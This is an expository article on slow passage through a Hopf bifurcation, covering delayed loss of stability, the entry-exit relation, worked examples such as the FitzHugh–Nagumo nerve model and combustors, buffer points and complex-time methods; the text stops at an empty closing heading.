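# Slow Passage Through a Hopf Bifurcation and Delayed Loss of Stability

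## Hopf bifurcations and what changes when the parameter moves

A Hopf bifurcation is a point at which a system at rest loses its stability and starts to oscillate. It occurs at a critical value of some parameter, such as the current entering a nerve cell or the supply voltage of a circuit. Below that value small disturbances die out, and above it they grow into a lasting oscillation. This description assumes that the parameter is held fixed. If the parameter instead drifts slowly through the critical value, the system usually stays close to its old resting state for a while after that state has become unstable, sometimes for a long time, and then abruptly starts to oscillate. Mathematicians call this delayed loss of stability, or slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation.

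A flame in a gas burner, for example, can amplify its own sound. A pressure wave disturbs the flame, which then releases heat in bursts, and bursts that coincide with the greatest compression strengthen the wave. In *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation*, Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues (2018) studied a laboratory combustor in which a richer mixture of methane and air makes this feedback stronger than the chamber's natural damping. The chamber then oscillates at about 150 hertz and more than 150 decibels. They first recorded it at a series of fixed mixtures and then enriched the mixture steadily over four seconds. On average, the mixture became richer before the oscillation began than the fixed-mixture recordings would suggest. Until then the chamber produced only the small pressure fluctuations of an ordinary turbulent flame,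 and the oscillation began suddenly, at a larger amplitude than a very gradual change would have produced.

### Steady states, eigenvalues and the Hopf bifurcation

A steady state is a state that a system stays in unless disturbed, like a pendulum hanging at rest. A small displacement from it, called a disturbance and written as a vector u, approximately follows the linear equation du/dt = Au. The matrix A describes how strongly each variable affects the rate of change of every variable. The solutions are combinations of terms e^(λt), where the numbers λ are the eigenvalues of A.

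An eigenvalue is in general a complex number, λ = a + iω. Its real part a is a growth rate. The disturbance changes in size as e^(at), so it shrinks when a is negative and grows when a is positive. The imaginary part ω is a frequency in radians per unit of time, so the disturbance oscillates with period 2π/ω. With λ = −0.1 + 2i, for instance, each oscillation takes about 3.1 time units and is about 27% smaller than the one before. In a system with real variables, complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a ± iω.

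The eigenvalues depend on the control parameter, which an operator or the environment sets from outside the system. At a Hopf bifurcation, one pair a ± iω crosses the imaginary axis at non-zero speed, from negative a to positive a, while every other eigenvalue keeps a negative real part. Since ω is not zero at the crossing, no eigenvalue vanishes there, so the steady state survives. The delay depends on this survival, because the system can remain near the steady state even after it changes from attracting to repelling. At a saddle-node bifurcation, the stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear, so the system can no longer stay near it.

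### The standard model

The simplest equation with a Hopf bifurcation has a single complex variable z:

dz/dt = (μ + iω)z − |z|²z

The steady state is z = 0. The modulus |z| is the amplitude of the oscillation and the angle of z is its phase. The real part of z could stand for the deviation of the burner pressure from its resting value. The term μz makes a small disturbance grow or shrink at the rate μ, the control parameter. The term iωz rotates z around the origin at frequency ω without changing its size. The last term, −|z|²z, is negligible while z is small and damps the oscillation once z is large. Near a typical Hopf bifurcation of the gradual kind, a change of variables brings a system's equations close to this form, though the last term may then also shift the frequency slightly as the amplitude grows.

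Writing z = re^(iθ) separates the two motions. The phase advances at the constant rate dθ/dt = ω, and the amplitude obeys

dr/dt = μr − r³

For negative μ, the only resting value is r = 0, and every disturbance decays. For positive μ, r = 0 repels, and a second resting value, which attracts, appears at r = √μ. This second value describes a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation to which nearby motions return. Its amplitude is 0.1 at μ = 0.01 and 0.5 at μ = 0.25.

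This is the supercritical case. When μ is held at successively higher values, the oscillation grows continuously from zero, gradually enough that an operator could notice it and back off. In the subcritical case, the cubic term has the opposite sign and pushes disturbances outward, so a higher-order term has to limit the growth, as in dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵. As μ passes zero, the amplitude jumps from 0 to about 1. Returning μ to zero does not undo the jump, because the large oscillation survives until μ falls to −1/4. Between −1/4 and 0, rest and oscillation are both stable. Tony, Subarna and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, found this pattern in a one-metre duct with an electric heater. When they raised the power very gradually, the sound set in at about 828 watts, and when they lowered it, the sound persisted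 until the power was 21% below that value. This gap is called hysteresis, and it exists however slowly the parameter changes. It is distinct from the delay that a moving parameter causes, although a burner can show both.

### The same system with a moving parameter

Parameters outside textbooks rarely sit still. Berglund (1999), in *Dynamic bifurcations*, gives some typical reasons: nobody controls the climate that acts on an ecosystem, and experimenters sweep a voltage or a temperature on purpose, to map where the behaviour of a device changes. The simplest drift is a linear ramp,

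μ = μ₀ + εt

with a negative starting value μ₀ and a ramp rate ε that is small compared with the system's own rates. The frozen system is the same system with μ held constant. Strictly speaking only the frozen system has a Hopf bifurcation, since the term describes how behaviour differs from one fixed parameter value to the next. For the ramped version *Slow passage through a Hopf-like bifurcation in piecewise linear systems* (2021) uses the names dynamic Hopf bifurcation and delayed Hopf bifurcation, both of which are common.

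Well before the threshold, the frozen picture is a good guide to the ramped system. By a theorem in Berglund's review, a solution exists that follows the stable steady state at a distance of order ε and attracts nearby solutions exponentially fast. This strong attraction also causes the delay. If the standard model starts at μ₀ = −0.5 with an amplitude of 0.1 and is ramped at ε = 0.01, the amplitude shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ by the time μ reaches zero, fifty time units later. The disturbance then grows, but from this tiny size and at a rate that starts from zero. At μ = 0.25 the frozen system would oscillate with amplitude 0.5, while the ramped one is still below 10⁻⁵. The amplitude returns to 0.1 only near μ = 0.5, where the growth since the threshold has cancelled the contraction before it. It then climbs to about 0.7 within about seven time units, during which μ increases by only 0.07.

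The static threshold is the parameter value at which the steady state of the frozen system loses stability, here μ = 0. The exit point is the value at which the ramped system leaves the old steady state, here μ = 0.5. The delay is the difference between them, also 0.5. The exit point depends on the amplitude chosen as the criterion for leaving, but only slightly when growth is this fast. Lowering the criterion from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the exit point from 0.50 to 0.45.

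The delay is measured by how far the parameter moves, and it can increase even when the elapsed time decreases. In simulations of their combustor model, Bonciolini and colleagues found that a faster ramp brought the pressure to a danger level in less time but at a higher parameter value.

Slowing the ramp does not remove the delay either. In the standard model, if the ramp is ten times slower, the solution still leaves the steady state at μ = 0.5 but takes ten times as long to get there. Neishtadt (2026), in *On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations*, states the general result that in an analytic system (one whose equations are given by convergent power series), the parameter moves past the threshold by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the ramp slows. By contrast, in a saddle-node bifurcation, where the steady state disappears, the lag is proportional to ε^(2/3)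 according to Berglund, so a ramp ten times slower reduces it almost fivefold.

The Hopf result is mathematically exact, but a physical system would need extremely little noise to match it. With ε = 0.001, the amplitude in the example would fall to about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶ at the threshold. Any real device has noise far above that level, which ends the delay sooner. The standard model also keeps its steady state at z = 0 throughout the ramp, whereas in a burner the resting temperature and pressure shift as the mixture changes. In analytic systems the delay still occurs when the steady state moves, but it can then have an upper limit.

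Ramping the parameter also makes a supercritical bifurcation behave more like a subcritical one in practice. In the frozen supercritical system, the oscillation's amplitude grows from zero at the threshold. The ramped system leaves the equilibrium at μ = 0.5, where the limit cycle is already large, so it jumps. Berglund notes that this affects feedback controllers designed to turn a subcritical bifurcation into a supercritical one, so that a device that loses stability oscillates only within bounds. If the parameter is moving, the jump returns. He proposed a controller that suppresses the delay by reducing the frequency of the critical eigenvalues to zero at the threshold and creating new stable steady states there for the system to follow.

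### How the subject developed

M. A. Shishkova, a member of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin's school, first described the delay at a Hopf bifurcation in 1973. Nefedov and Schneider (1996), in *Delayed exchange of stabilities in singularly perturbed systems*, give a slightly simplified version of her example, which is the standard model with ω of size one and a ramped parameter. They show that a solution starting when the parameter is −0.7 leaves the steady state at +0.7. Shishkova's original example was harder because its steady state moved during the ramp. She handled this by letting time take complex values, as most later proofs have done.

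S. Karimov extended her results in 1985, and Anatoly Neishtadt then developed the general theory in two papers. *Differentsial'nye Uravneniya* received both in July 1986 and published Neishtadt (1987), *Prolongation of the loss of stability in the case of dynamic bifurcations*, in December 1987 and its second part, Neishtadt (1988), in February 1988. The papers showed that the delay always occurs in analytic systems and gave formulas for its length. They also identified systems that have derivatives of every order but no delay, so smoothness in the ordinary sense does not guarantee one.

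Physicists and applied mathematicians found similar effects while studying lasers. A laser begins to emit coherent light when its pumping power passes a first threshold, and Thomas Erneux and Paul Mandel published an analysis of slow passage through this threshold in 1983. The bifurcation there is steady, meaning that a single real eigenvalue crosses zero and the system moves to a new constant state without oscillating. Richard Haberman had noticed a delay at a related steady bifurcation in 1979, and Stephen Schecter later proved Haberman's conjecture about its length. *The slow passage through a steady bifurcation* (Mandel and Erneux, 1987) includes "delay and memory effects" in its subtitle. The memory effect is the dependence of the exit point on where the ramp started. In the standard model, for example, starting at −0.3 instead of −0.5 moves the exit to 0.3.

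The other line of work was on nerve cells. Eric Jakobsson and Rita Guttman reported in 1980 that the squid giant axon, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations that model it, eventually fire repetitively however slowly the injected current is raised. The current at which firing begins does not simply rise or fall with the speed of the ramp. To explain this puzzle, Rinzel and Baer (1988), in *Threshold for repetitive activity for a slow stimulus ramp*, traced the onset of firing to a memory effect that depends on fluctuations. The laser and nerve work shared people as well as mathematics, since Steven Baer and Erneux had written together in 1986 on oscillations near a Hopf bifurcation.

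The literature has since spread to chemistry, ecology, epidemiology and climate modelling, and it still has no settled name for the phenomenon, which is called stability loss delay, bifurcation delay or delayed Hopf bifurcation. In *Dynamical phenomena connected with stability loss of equilibria and periodic trajectories*, Neishtadt and Treschev (2021) survey systems with constant and slowly varying parameters. When the parameter is constant, they ask whether stability loss is soft or hard, which corresponds closely to whether onset is gradual or sudden. When it varies slowly, they concentrate on the delay.

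In Shishkova's example, the delay has a maximum. Neishtadt showed in 2026 that this example, which had looked typical for decades, is a degenerate case in which two normally non-zero coefficients vanish. He also worked out the maximum delay for the non-degenerate case.

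## Calculating the delay from contraction before the threshold and growth after it

In the standard model, a ramp that starts at μ = −0.5 leads to oscillation near μ = +0.5, whether the ramp rate ε is 0.01 or 0.001. A short calculation explains why these two values are symmetric about zero and why the onset barely depends on ε. The calculation uses only the growth rate of small disturbances, so it also applies to other systems with a Hopf bifurcation.

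### From growth rate to exit point

While the amplitude r is small, the cubic term of the standard model hardly matters. At the start of the example, with μ = −0.5 and r = 0.1, the linear term contributes −0.05 to dr/dt and the cubic term only −0.001. Without the cubic term, the amplitude obeys

dr/dt = μr

Dividing both sides by r gives the relative growth, which is the rate of change of the natural logarithm of r:

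d(ln r)/dt = μ

The parameter rises at the speed dμ/dt = ε. Replacing dt by dμ/ε therefore gives an equation for how the amplitude changes as the parameter advances:

d(ln r)/dμ = μ/ε

Integrating from the starting value μ₀, where the amplitude is r₀, up to a later value μ yields

ln(r/r₀) = (μ² − μ₀²)/(2ε)

The right-hand side starts at zero, falls until μ reaches the static threshold because the steady state is attracting, and then rises. It returns to zero at μ = −μ₀, where the deviation has regained its starting size. Beyond this point, the deviation is larger than at any earlier point in the ramp, so the exit point is −μ₀. The frequency ω does not affect this result because rotation around the steady state does not change the distance from it.

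In a general system, the two critical eigenvalues are a(μ) ± iω(μ), and the growth rate a(μ) need not equal μ. The same steps then give a logarithm of (1/ε) times the integral of a(μ) along the ramp. The deviation returns to its starting size when

∫ a(μ) dμ = 0, taken from the entry value to the exit value.

The entry-exit relation states that, on a graph of the growth rate against the parameter, the area between the curve and the axis from entry to the threshold equals the area from the threshold to exit. If the curve is a straight line over this range, the two areas are equal triangles, so the exit is as far past the threshold as the entry was before it. If the curve flattens out after the threshold, growth is slower than the earlier contraction and the exit is farther from the threshold than the entry was.

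The derivation leaves out three features of a real system. The system's other eigenvalues stay negative, so disturbances in those directions die out. The shape of the oscillation changes with the parameter, which multiplies the amplitude by a factor that does not grow as ε shrinks. Because the exponents of contraction and growth are proportional to 1/ε, this factor shifts the exit by at most order ε. A system that starts well away from its steady state must first fall towards it, but Berglund (2001), in *Perturbation Theory of Dynamical Systems*, shows that the parameter moves only by order ε|log ε| in that time.

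When the steady state moves during the ramp, the relation still holds in analytic systems, but only up to a limit called the buffer point. Starting the ramp earlier does not delay the exit past that point.

Neishtadt states the relation in terms of the slow time τ = εt. He integrates the critical eigenvalue along the ramp to obtain a complex phase Ψ(τ), whose real part has its minimum at the threshold. The entry-exit map pairs each moment before the threshold with the later moment at which the real part of Ψ has the same value. *Uncertainty Transformation via Hopf Bifurcation in Fast-Slow Systems* (2015) uses the same map and calls the paired moments the asymptotic moments of falling and jumping. Because the relation is stated in terms of time, it also covers a parameter that changes at a varying rate.

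For the standard model, the full equation with its cubic term has an exact solution, so the approximation is easy to check. Berglund derives it in his lecture notes. If E(t) stands for the amplification that the linear equation predicts, the true amplitude is

r(t) = r₀E(t) / √(1 + 2r₀²∫E² dt)

In the example with μ₀ = −0.5, ε = 0.01 and r₀ = 0.1, the denominator lowers the amplitude at μ = 0.5 by only about 2%. Beyond that point, E and the denominator both become very large, and r approaches √μ, the amplitude of the limit cycle.

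### The worked example and the abrupt departure

For μ₀ = −0.5 and ε = 0.01, the exponent at the threshold is −0.25/0.02 = −12.5, so the deviation has shrunk to about 4 millionths of its starting size. For ε = 0.001, the exponent is −125. The table lists the amplitudes from the linear formula for a starting deviation of 0.1, next to the frozen system's oscillation amplitude, √μ.

| μ | Amplitude at ε = 0.01 | Amplitude at ε = 0.001 | Frozen limit cycle |
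|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| −0.25 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴² | none |
| 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.0011 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.63 |
| 0.45 | 0.0093 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

The amplitude at the threshold differs between the two ramps by almost fifty orders of magnitude, yet it returns to 0.1 at the same parameter value in both. A ramp ten times slower spends ten times as long on each side of the threshold. This multiplies the contraction and growth exponents by the same factor, so they still cancel at μ = 0.5. The exit point therefore does not depend on ε at leading order as ε tends to zero.

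The table also shows why the departure looks abrupt. The growth rate is zero at the threshold but reaches 0.5 by the exit, where the amplitude doubles about every 1.4 time units. During one doubling, the parameter moves by 0.014 at the faster ramp rate and by 0.0014 at the slower one. Near the exit, the amplitude grows from r₁ to a larger value r₂ over a parameter range of roughly (ε/|μ₀|) ln(r₂/r₁). Growth from 0.001 to 0.1 therefore spans about 0.09 when ε = 0.01, and only about 0.009 when ε = 0.001. On a graph of the whole ramp, the climb at the slower rate would look like a vertical step.

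The deviation grows for half of the ramp, but for most of that time it is too small to see. In the faster case, an observer who can detect amplitudes above 0.001 sees nothing until μ = 0.4.

Even a supercritical system therefore jumps to an amplitude of about √|μ₀|, the size of the limit cycle at the exit point −μ₀. The jump is larger when the ramp starts further from the threshold. A sufficiently slow ramp from −0.04 would end in a jump to 0.2, compared with about 0.7 for the ramp from −0.5.

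### What the system carries over from the start

The memory effect comes from the small deviation that remains as the system settles onto its steady state. With ε = 0.01 and a starting deviation of 0.1, a ramp from −0.3 reaches the threshold with an amplitude of 1.1 × 10⁻³, and a ramp from −0.5 reaches it with 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. Both amplitudes look like rest, but the larger one needs less growth to become visible, so the ramp from −0.3 exits earlier, at 0.3.

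The size of the initial disturbance matters much less than the place where the ramp starts. If the system counts as having left when its amplitude reaches r_out, the linear formula gives

μ_out² = μ₀² + 2ε ln(r_out/r₀)

The exit depends only weakly on r₀, which appears inside a logarithm multiplied by ε. Reducing r₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the exit from 0.50 to 0.54 at ε = 0.01, and only to 0.505 at ε = 0.001. With r₀ = 0.1, starting the ramp at −0.6 instead of −0.5 moves the exit to 0.6 for both values of ε.

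In a medium that extends through space, the exit can differ from place to place. *Delayed Hopf bifurcations in reaction-diffusion systems in two space dimensions* (Goh, Kaper and Vo, 2024) studies the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, which amounts to the standard model at every point of a plane, with diffusion linking neighbouring points. A disturbance that is uniform across the plane regrows everywhere at −μ₀. A bump-shaped disturbance regrows at its centre first, and the exit comes later further out, by an amount that increases with the square of the distance. For a ramp from −0.5 at ε = 0.01, a bump that initially falls off with distance d as e^(−d²/4), and a diffusion coefficient equal to ε, the paper's formula puts the exit at about 0.51 in the centre and 0.57 at a distance of 5. The disturbance at that distance started several hundred times smaller, so it needs more growth to reach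 the same size.

### A test on a model nerve

The standard model has a steady state that never moves and a growth rate that is exactly linear. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel (1989), in *The slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation*, tried the theory on a system with neither convenience, the FitzHugh–Nagumo model. This two-variable simplification of the Hodgkin–Huxley nerve equations is

dv/dt = −v(v − 0.2)(v − 1) − w + I
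dw/dt = b(v − 0.4w), with b = 0.05

Here v is the voltage across the cell membrane, w is a slower recovery current that opposes it, and I is the stimulus current, the control parameter. The resting values of v and w both increase with I. In the frozen system, the resting state loses stability at I = 0.273 through a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, and the nerve then fires repetitively.

They started the current at 0.05, which is 0.223 below the static threshold, and raised it at a rate of ε = 5 × 10⁻⁴. The mirror-image formula therefore predicts that oscillation begins 0.223 above the threshold, at 0.496. In the simulation it began at 0.490, so the predicted delay is within 3% of the simulated one.

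The close match is partly luck, because the growth rate of disturbances in the model does not follow a straight line. It is −0.088 at I = 0.05 but only +0.069 at I = 0.496, so disturbances grow more slowly after the threshold than they decay before it. Integrating the model's actual growth rate, instead of a straight line, gives an exit at about 0.516.

A second correction works in the opposite direction. While the current rises, the recovery variable w lags behind its resting value, and v is higher than it would be at rest. Since the resting value of w rises by about one unit per unit of current, dw/dt is close to ε during the ramp. Inserting this in the two equations shows that the moving nerve has the voltage that would belong, at rest, to a current higher by about

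ε/(0.4b)

At ε = 5 × 10⁻⁴ this lead is 0.025, so the nerve's state becomes unstable when the current is near 0.248 instead of 0.273. This shortens the contracting part of the ramp and lengthens the growing part. At this ramp rate, the lead lowers the exit current by more than the curved growth rate raises it. The extra growth needed to turn the small initial mismatch into a full oscillation offsets most of this net decrease.

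### Where the simple formula fails

The lead is proportional to ε, so it approaches zero for very slow ramps, as the theory requires, but it can be substantial at moderate speeds. At ε = 10⁻³, the estimate above gives a lead of 0.05, nearly a quarter of the mirror-image delay of 0.223. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel found that, without noise, moderately fast ramps shorten the delay. How slow a ramp must be for the formula to be accurate depends on the system. In computer simulations of very slow ramps, however, rounding error stops the contraction long before the theoretical minimum.

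The same mechanism can also make oscillation start before the static threshold. Baer, Erneux and Rinzel found that this can happen when the Hopf bifurcation has a low frequency, with oscillation starting near I = 0.225 when the threshold was 0.25. The frequency in this model is close to √b, and it was 0.22 radians per unit of time in the example above. If the other constants keep their values, a threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a b of about 0.01 and a frequency of about 0.1. The lead is then five times larger than before, and a ramp of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would put the nerve's state 0.125 ahead. The state would become unstable when the current was only about 0.125, so the disturbance would have a long time to grow before the current reached 0.25.

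The derivation assumes that the parameter changes slowly compared with the system's own motion. A system with a lower oscillation frequency takes longer to adjust to the changing parameter, so the assumption fails at smaller values of ε.

The opposite effect of ramp speed also occurs. Cantisán, Yanchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping*, found that faster ramps lengthen the delay. Their derivation is close to the one above, but it includes a waiting time T during which the parameter stays at its starting value before the ramp begins. In the standard model the deviation shrinks at the rate |μ₀| during the wait, and the exit formula becomes

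μ_out² = μ₀² + 2ε [ln(r_out/r₀) + |μ₀|T]

The contraction during the wait does not depend on the speed of the ramp that follows. A slow ramp produces more growth over a given parameter range, so it offsets the extra contraction within a smaller range than a fast ramp does. With μ₀ = −0.5, equal starting and exit amplitudes and T = 20, the exit is at μ = 0.67 when ε = 0.01 and at μ = 0.52 when ε = 0.001.

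They applied their version to the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection in a heated fluid. At a heating parameter of 1, the state without flow loses stability through a pitchfork bifurcation, in which a single real eigenvalue crosses zero and two new steady states appear. The entry-exit calculation is the same, with the real eigenvalue replacing a(μ). They set the starting deviation to 1, the waiting time to 100 and the exit amplitude to 0.01. For a ramp starting at 0.9, their condition gives an exit 0.142 above the threshold when ε = 0.001 and 0.335 above it when ε = 0.01.

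The sign of the effect depends on the bracket in the formula. Waiting makes the bracket larger, and an exit amplitude below the starting deviation makes it smaller. For a Lorenz ramp that starts at 0.95, the wait contributes +4.56 and the exit amplitude −4.61. These nearly cancel, so the exit hardly depends on the ramp rate. Cantisán and colleagues likewise observed that the curves for different ramp rates come together when the start is close to the threshold. They dispute earlier work that treated the delay as independent of ε, but the disagreement is limited because their condition reduces to the entry-exit relation as ε tends to zero with the waiting time fixed.

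They also simulated the FitzHugh–Nagumo model with the constants used in 1989 and again reported a delay that grows with the ramp rate, contrary to the result of Baer, Erneux and Rinzel. Numerical precision could explain the difference. Their ramps from I = 0.05, the starting current used in 1989, were already in the regime where rounding error limits the contraction, and in that regime a faster ramp leads to a later exit. The waiting time cannot be the reason, because they found that it barely affects the exit when the steady state moves with the parameter. In that case the start of the ramp creates a new deviation however well the system has settled.

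### Ramps that speed up or slow down

All the ramps so far rise at a constant speed. Baer and Gaekel (2008) point out in *Slow acceleration and deacceleration through a Hopf bifurcation* that most theoretical work assumes this. Using numerical and analytic methods, they found that a slowly accelerating ramp raises the parameter value at which oscillation begins and a slowly decelerating ramp lowers it.

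The entry-exit relation gives the reason once it is written in terms of time. The growth rate, added up over time, must come to zero. A parameter that passes through a range quickly spends little time there, so that range counts for less. If the ramp has speed s(μ), the condition is

∫ a(μ)/s(μ) dμ = 0

An accelerating ramp moves more slowly through the stable side, where the deviation shrinks, than through the unstable side, so it must go further past the threshold before growth cancels the earlier decay. Suppose the speed in the standard model is ε(1 + μ), which doubles between the start at μ = −0.5 and the threshold. The integral of μ/(1 + μ) is μ − ln(1 + μ), which returns to its starting value at the exit, μ = 0.76. With the decelerating speed ε(1 − μ), the exit is at 0.37. A constant-speed ramp exits at 0.50, and all three ramps have the same speed at the threshold. Neither shifted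 exit depends on ε, so slowing the whole ramp does not remove the effect of its shape.

Baer and Gaekel applied the theory to two cases in which a constant speed would be a poor assumption. One is the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that can oscillate between colours. If it isn't stirred, isolated spots can start oscillating and become pacemakers that send out rings of waves. The other is elliptic bursting, in which a nerve cell alternates between silence and bursts of firing as a slow internal variable carries it back and forth across a Hopf bifurcation. They conclude that their results hold for all systems in which slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation triggers oscillation.

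## Why the delay has an upper limit when the steady state moves

In a burner or a nerve cell, unlike in the standard model, the steady state shifts with the control parameter μ, so the system always lags slightly behind it. This lag does not destroy the delay. With ω = 1 and a steady state that moves by one unit for each unit of μ, a ramp from μ = −0.5 still exits at 0.5, both at ε = 0.001 and at a rate ten times slower. At ε = 0.001, the system trails the steady state by about 0.001 on reaching the threshold, whereas the deviation there in the standard model is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶. If the lag grew from that point like any other disturbance, it would reach 0.1 near μ = 0.10, and the slower ramp would exit near 0.04.

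### How the push averages out

Let z be the deviation from the moving steady state, and let τ = εt be zero at the threshold, so that τ and the control parameter μ are the same number. While z is small, it obeys

ε dz/dτ = (τ + iω)z + εh

The constant h is how far the steady state moves per unit change in the parameter. It always pushes the system in the same direction, while the term iωz rotates the deviation around the steady state.

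A push at a moment s creates a small deviation of its own. By the steps that led to the entry-exit relation, this deviation changes in size by the factor e^((τ²−s²)/2ε) by the time the parameter reaches τ. It also turns through the angle ω(τ − s)/ε. The total is the sum of all these contributions since the start τ₀, plus what remains of the starting deviation z₀:

z(τ) = z₀ e^([τ² − τ₀² + 2iω(τ − τ₀)]/2ε) + h ∫ e^([τ² − s² + 2iω(τ − s)]/2ε) ds, with s running from τ₀ to τ

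Pushes near the threshold count most, because earlier ones shrink before they grow and later ones miss part of the growth. The weight of each push follows a bell curve, e^(−s²/2ε). Successive pushes also meet the rotating deviation at different angles, so over a full turn they almost cancel. For a ramp that starts early and runs well past the threshold, the sum is a standard integral:

∫ e^(−s²/2ε) e^(−iωs/ε) ds = √(2πε) e^(−ω²/2ε)

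Without rotation the last factor would be 1. With ω = 1 and ε = 0.01 it is about 2 × 10⁻²².

The deviation therefore has a part that stays small and a part that grows. The first is the lag, −εh/(τ + iω), which remains of order ε on both sides of the threshold. The second is the tiny residue of the cancellation, whose size is

h√(2πε) e^((τ² − ω²)/2ε)

This expression stays negligible until τ comes close to ω and becomes very large soon afterwards. Starting the ramp earlier than −ω does not postpone this growth, because the starting point does not appear in the formula. The limiting value, here τ = ω, is called the buffer point.

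The table gives the sizes of the two growing parts at the threshold, one from the starting deviation and the other from the push. The values are for ω = 1, ε = 0.01, h = 1, a starting deviation of 0.1 and an exit amplitude of 0.1.

| Start | From the start | From the push | Exit, fixed steady state | Exit, moving steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻²³ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
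| −0.8 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻²³ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −1.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁻²³ | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻²³ | 2.00 | 0.99 |

The part that is larger at the threshold determines the exit. Berglund reaches the same result for ω = 1 in his lecture notes, where the system stays near the steady state until τ reaches the smaller of −τ₀ and 1. Kaper and Vo (2018), in *Delayed bifurcation phenomena in reaction–diffusion equations*, solve the equation for any frequency and find that the exit comes at ω if the ramp starts before −ω.

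At the buffer point of this example, the growth rate equals the angular frequency, so the amplitude multiplies by e^(2π), or about 535, in every cycle. A burner that oscillates at 150 hertz has an angular frequency of about 940 radians per second. If its frequency stayed constant and its growth rate rose linearly, it would reach the buffer point only when disturbances were growing at 940 per second. In practice, noise would end the delay long before that. The buffer point matters more for slow oscillations. Berglund's feedback controller works because the frequency is zero at the threshold, which puts the buffer point there too.

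### A limit that series expansions miss

Berglund presents this example as a warning about the usual way to approximate a slowly ramped system, which is to write its solution as a series in powers of ε. Here the series begins with the lag −εh/(τ + iω), and all its terms are finite at every real τ, so the solution appears to stay close to the steady state for ever. The residue e^(−ω²/2ε) determines when the system leaves, but it is missing from every term because it is smaller than any power of ε.

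Geometrically, the same residue is the gap between two solutions, one that has followed the steady state since the distant past and one that will stay near it into the distant future. If they were the same solution, a system could cross the threshold and stay near the steady state indefinitely. In the example, they differ at the threshold by h√(2πε) e^(−ω²/2ε). Neishtadt likewise relates the buffer point to an exponentially small mismatch between such solutions.

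*Slow passage through a Hopf-like bifurcation in piecewise linear systems* studies a model whose attracting and repelling solutions join exactly for suitable parameter values, and the delay then has no finite maximum. When the model has an equilibrium on the repelling side, that equilibrium blocks the passage, and all solutions that come close enough to it leave at the same parameter value. This value is a buffer point, which here can be explained without complex numbers.

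A few starting states stay near the steady state past the buffer point. This happens when what remains of the starting deviation has the right size and angle to cancel what remains of the push. For a ramp from −1 in the example, the starting deviation must be about 0.25. For a ramp from −1.1 it would have to be about 9,000, far outside the range in which the equation holds. For a ramp from −0.8 it would have to be about 4 × 10⁻⁹ from the lagging solution, set with great precision. This agrees with Neishtadt's general description, in which the exceptions are systems that settle onto the steady state close to the critical starting time.

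### Following the system through complex time

The worked equation is simple enough to solve. Neishtadt's method, which extends Shishkova's use of complex time, also applies to systems with more variables, nonlinear terms and several slowly changing parameters. Complex time has no physical meaning here, but analytic equations determine their solutions at complex times as well as real ones. A solution can therefore be followed from a real time before the threshold to a real time after it along a path through complex time. This path leads to the same final state as the real axis if the equations stay analytic between the two.

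The aim is to find a detour along which the deviation neither grows nor shrinks. The real part of Neishtadt's phase Ψ measures the accumulated growth. In the worked example Ψ = τ²/2 + iωτ, and at the complex time τ = u − iv its real part is

Re Ψ = ½[u² − (ω − v)² + ω²]

A detour along which this quantity is constant has the required property. With ω = 1, the detour leaves the real axis at −0.5, goes down to v = 0.13 below it, and returns to it at +0.5. Along this path, the push only makes the deviation oscillate by an amount of order ε. A system close to its steady state at −0.5 is therefore still close at +0.5, even though deviations along the real axis first shrink by an enormous factor and then grow by the same factor.

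In general, Neishtadt describes a path as τ = Γ(s), where s is a real number. Movement along the path multiplies the eigenvalue λ₁ by the path's direction Γ′(s). The path is neutral when Γ′(s)λ₁ is purely imaginary, since an imaginary eigenvalue causes rotation without growth. He calls such a path iso-expanding, a name that Carles Simó suggested. The path is neutral for only one of the two critical eigenvalues, and deviations associated with the other could grow along it. Because the original equations are real, he can avoid this problem by replacing the complex system with one that has one equation fewer and a time lag.

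The earlier the entry, the further the neutral path must go below the real axis to reach an exit. In the example, the path from −1 runs in a straight line down to τ = −i, where the eigenvalue τ + i is zero, and then in a straight line up to +1. The path from −2 never reaches the right side, because it satisfies u² = 3 + (1 − v)². This keeps u at or below −1.73, and the path continues downwards on the left. Neutral paths connect entries later than −1 to their exits, and the path through the zero of the eigenvalue is the limit of these paths. It meets the real axis at the critical entry time, −1, and the buffer point, +1.

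Other systems can have a different obstacle. Neishtadt lists two typical ones, a complex time at which an eigenvalue vanishes and a complex time at which the two critical eigenvalues coincide. Perturbation arguments on the real axis don't reveal either, so he and Berglund need the eigenvalues at complex parameter values to calculate a maximum delay. Berglund estimates that the buffer time is usually of the order of the frequency at the threshold.

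The limit can also come from infinitely far away in complex time. Milburn, Doppler and colleagues (2014), in *General description of quasi-adiabatic dynamical phenomena near exceptional points*, studied two coupled oscillators with different losses while their frequencies and coupling slowly went round a closed loop in a time T. They followed the ratio R between the amplitudes of the two joint modes of vibration. A value of R near zero attracts for a time T and then repels. The entry-exit relation alone would allow R to stay near zero for a further time T. In their explicit solution the delay is only T/2, because one term is negligible until then and grows exponentially afterwards. The eigenvalue keeps a constant size and only changes direction, so it does not vanish at any finite complex time.

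### Why ordinary smoothness is not enough

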